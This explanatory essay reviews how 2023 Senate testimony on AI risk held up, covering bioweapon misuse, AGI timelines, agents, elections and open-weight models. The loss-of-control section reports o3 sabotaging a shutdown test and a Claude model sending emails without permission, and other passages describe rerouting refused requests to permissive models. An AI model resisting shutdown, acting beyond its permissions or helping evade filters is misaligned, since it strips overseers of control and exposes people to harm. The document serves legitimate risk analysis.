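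Some evidence also comes from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. In one, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work on its weakest models, which the company thought had mostly given clerical help. In another, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

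Anthropic did not claim that anyone involved intended harm or that the cases showed an imminent threat. These people were also working scientists, several with state support, whereas Amodei had worried mainly that AI would let many more people attempt an attack. Nobody has publicly reported a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help.

Amodei was right to expect a serious change in what models could do by 2026, and his timing was good for a forecast based on early test results. His literal forecast, that models would supply everything that's missing, had clearly not come true by mid-2025, and nobody has shown a model doing so since. The "50-50" odds he gave on Patel's podcast now look more sensible than the "straightforward extrapolation" he presented to the senators.

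### Human-level AI

Bengio's forecast ranged from five years, the case that worried him most, to a couple of decades, which puts it between July 2028 and about 2043. The early end still looks possible. That is a more useful check than whether the whole forecast holds, because a range this wide is hard to get wrong.

In October 2025, Bengio, Dan Hendrycks and others published *A Definition of AGI*, which scores models against a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-4, the leading model when Bengio testified, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60 percent. A straight line through those two scores would reach 100 percent around the start of 2029, close to the end of Bengio's five years, but it is a poor guide because the remaining abilities may be the hardest. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

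Developers' assessments suggest a large gap remained in 2026, at least in research. In June, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5 "well below" its human engineers at automating AI research and development. A month later, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. These employees are unusually skilled, so a model could fall short of them and still meet Bengio's definition, which covers only most cognitive tasks and does not mention experts.

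Other researchers had also moved their forecasts earlier by the time of the forums. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, that date had been 2060. "Every task" is a much harder standard than Bengio's, so the survey doesn't contradict him. Forecasts in 2026 still ranged from the next few years to the middle of the century.

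Blumenthal's version of the forecast, that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, was wrong. By July 2025, models outperformed most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but they still could not do many things an ordinary office worker does.

### Agents and loss of control

Amodei was right that agents like Auto-GPT were not very effective in 2023, and right to expect them to improve. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI models, measured agents by how long the tasks they could complete would take a skilled person. GPT-4 could complete about half of the software tasks that took a person five minutes. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of those that took about an hour, and later agents could handle much longer tasks.

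Criminals and spies have also used AI for cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack roughly thirty organizations. Claude carried out the attacks itself instead of just giving advice, but it succeeded in only a few cases. A year later, Anthropic reported that AI had executed or directed most of the cyber operations in its latest set of cases. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours.

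People chose the targets in these operations and looked through what the agents stole, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. Another case of misuse bears on Russell's request for a ban on algorithms that decide to kill. A group in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select people as targets and detonate without a human decision. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of the code onto circuit boards.

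Tests give some support to Bengio's argument that a system might resist being turned off. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a shutdown would interrupt the work. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite explicit instructions to allow it. The situation was artificial and the model had no way to escape, so this was far from a system that nobody could stop. But Bengio had supported the idea mostly with logic in 2023, and the test showed a model doing something like what he described.

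Models have also gone beyond their instructions on more ordinary tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission during testing. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was more serious.

There is no publicly known case of people permanently losing control of an AI system. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned behavior by Claude Opus 5 as very low. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and comes from the company that made it. Bengio said only that loss of control "could emerge" within a few years, so almost no outcome would prove him wrong. Evidence since 2023 has made his account of how this could happen more believable, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

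### The 2024 elections

When Blumenthal asked about threats to the coming election, all three witnesses mentioned disinformation. Russell, who was the most specific, said that a system could read everything a person had published and write disinformation just for them, which would have "a far greater effect" than sending everyone the same message. A few days later, Bengio told a federal advisory committee to expect direct threats to the democratic process within one to three years (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

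The 2023 forecasts have partly come true. In January 2024, a political consultant used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice in calls that urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. The Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million.

Studies of the whole year found much less damage than many people had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to make without AI. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, but warned that they had too little data to be sure. The tailored campaigns Russell warned about could have used private messages, which are especially hard to study.

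Russell's claim about tailoring, the part of his warning that made AI sound much worse than older propaganda, has also fared badly in experiments. The best evidence is a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with AI models. The conversations changed opinions, but tailoring the arguments to each person added very little. The participants knew they were taking part in research, so a secret campaign might work differently.

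The witnesses correctly predicted that people would use AI to deceive voters, and none of them predicted that it would decide the election. Their testimony could have led a senator to expect a flood of effective AI disinformation in 2024, but that did not happen. Labels on machine-made images, which all three witnesses supported, would still have been reasonable.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models kept growing, as Amodei had feared. Meta released a model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024, and OpenAI, which had kept its leading models closed for years, published two open-weight models in August 2025. Governments allowed these releases, although Bengio had asked them to stop releases of this kind.

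Chinese companies soon became the most important source of these models, which Russell did not expect. He had visited China a month before the hearing and told the senators that its laboratories had "mostly been building copycat systems" and were not close in areas such as reasoning. Eighteen months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model from the previous month. Russell's assessment was among the witnesses' factual judgments that held up worst. This mattered for policy because an American license could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing.

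People have misused open-weight models in ways that are easy to document. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has found offenders using open image models to produce large numbers of child abuse images. Blumenthal had raised a similar problem with Stable Diffusion. Anthropic found a researcher linked to the Chinese military who was building software to plan attacks on air defenses. He used Claude but also ran a second model on his own internal network, where no AI company could monitor him or cut him off. Amodei had warned the senators about this loss of control over users.

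The evidence on mass casualties is weaker. Before OpenAI published its models in 2025, it trained one to be as dangerous as possible in biology. That model stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and was only slightly better than existing open models. Participants in the laboratory trial also gained little from using some of the best closed models of mid-2025 without safety filters. An attacker could expect roughly the same help from an open model of similar ability.

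That reassurance may not last, because open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by only months. If Anthropic is right that its 2026 models could meaningfully help a beginner make a known weapon, someone will probably release an open model with similar abilities fairly soon, unless developers find a way to leave out the dangerous knowledge.

Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that users cannot easily remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's initial training data. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it that knowledge later, and it kept its other abilities. But it could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt, and the method protects only models whose developers choose to use it.

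### Scoring a warning that people act on

Amodei's written forecast applied only if companies didn't add safeguards, so he can fairly reply that safeguards are the reason an attack didn't happen. But this condition also means he could claim success whether or not an attack took place.

The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against Amodei's warning. Someone who was evenly split in 2023 on whether he was right about the danger might have given an attack by the end of 2026 a 5 percent chance if he was right and a 0.1 percent chance if he was wrong. After seeing no attack, that person should lower their belief in the danger only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. These figures are invented, but the result would be similar for any event that was unlikely even if the warning was correct.

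Safeguards also can't fully explain the absence of an attack. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards. One platform in Anthropic's cases automatically redirected requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. If safeguards were this easy to get around and still no attack occurred, other obstacles must have mattered, such as the need for laboratory skill and materials, and the small number of people who want to carry one out.

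A better way to judge these warnings is to measure things that safeguards don't affect. Researchers can switch the filters off and see what beginners achieve, as Hong and colleagues did, then repeat the trial with each new generation of models. If the 2026 models helped beginners no more than the 2025 models did, that would be strong evidence against Amodei's warning, even though his company had taken precautions. Governments could also require developers to report how often people try to get help with weapons and how often the filters miss them. Anthropic has published individual cases, but a few striking examples from one company can't show whether the danger is growing.
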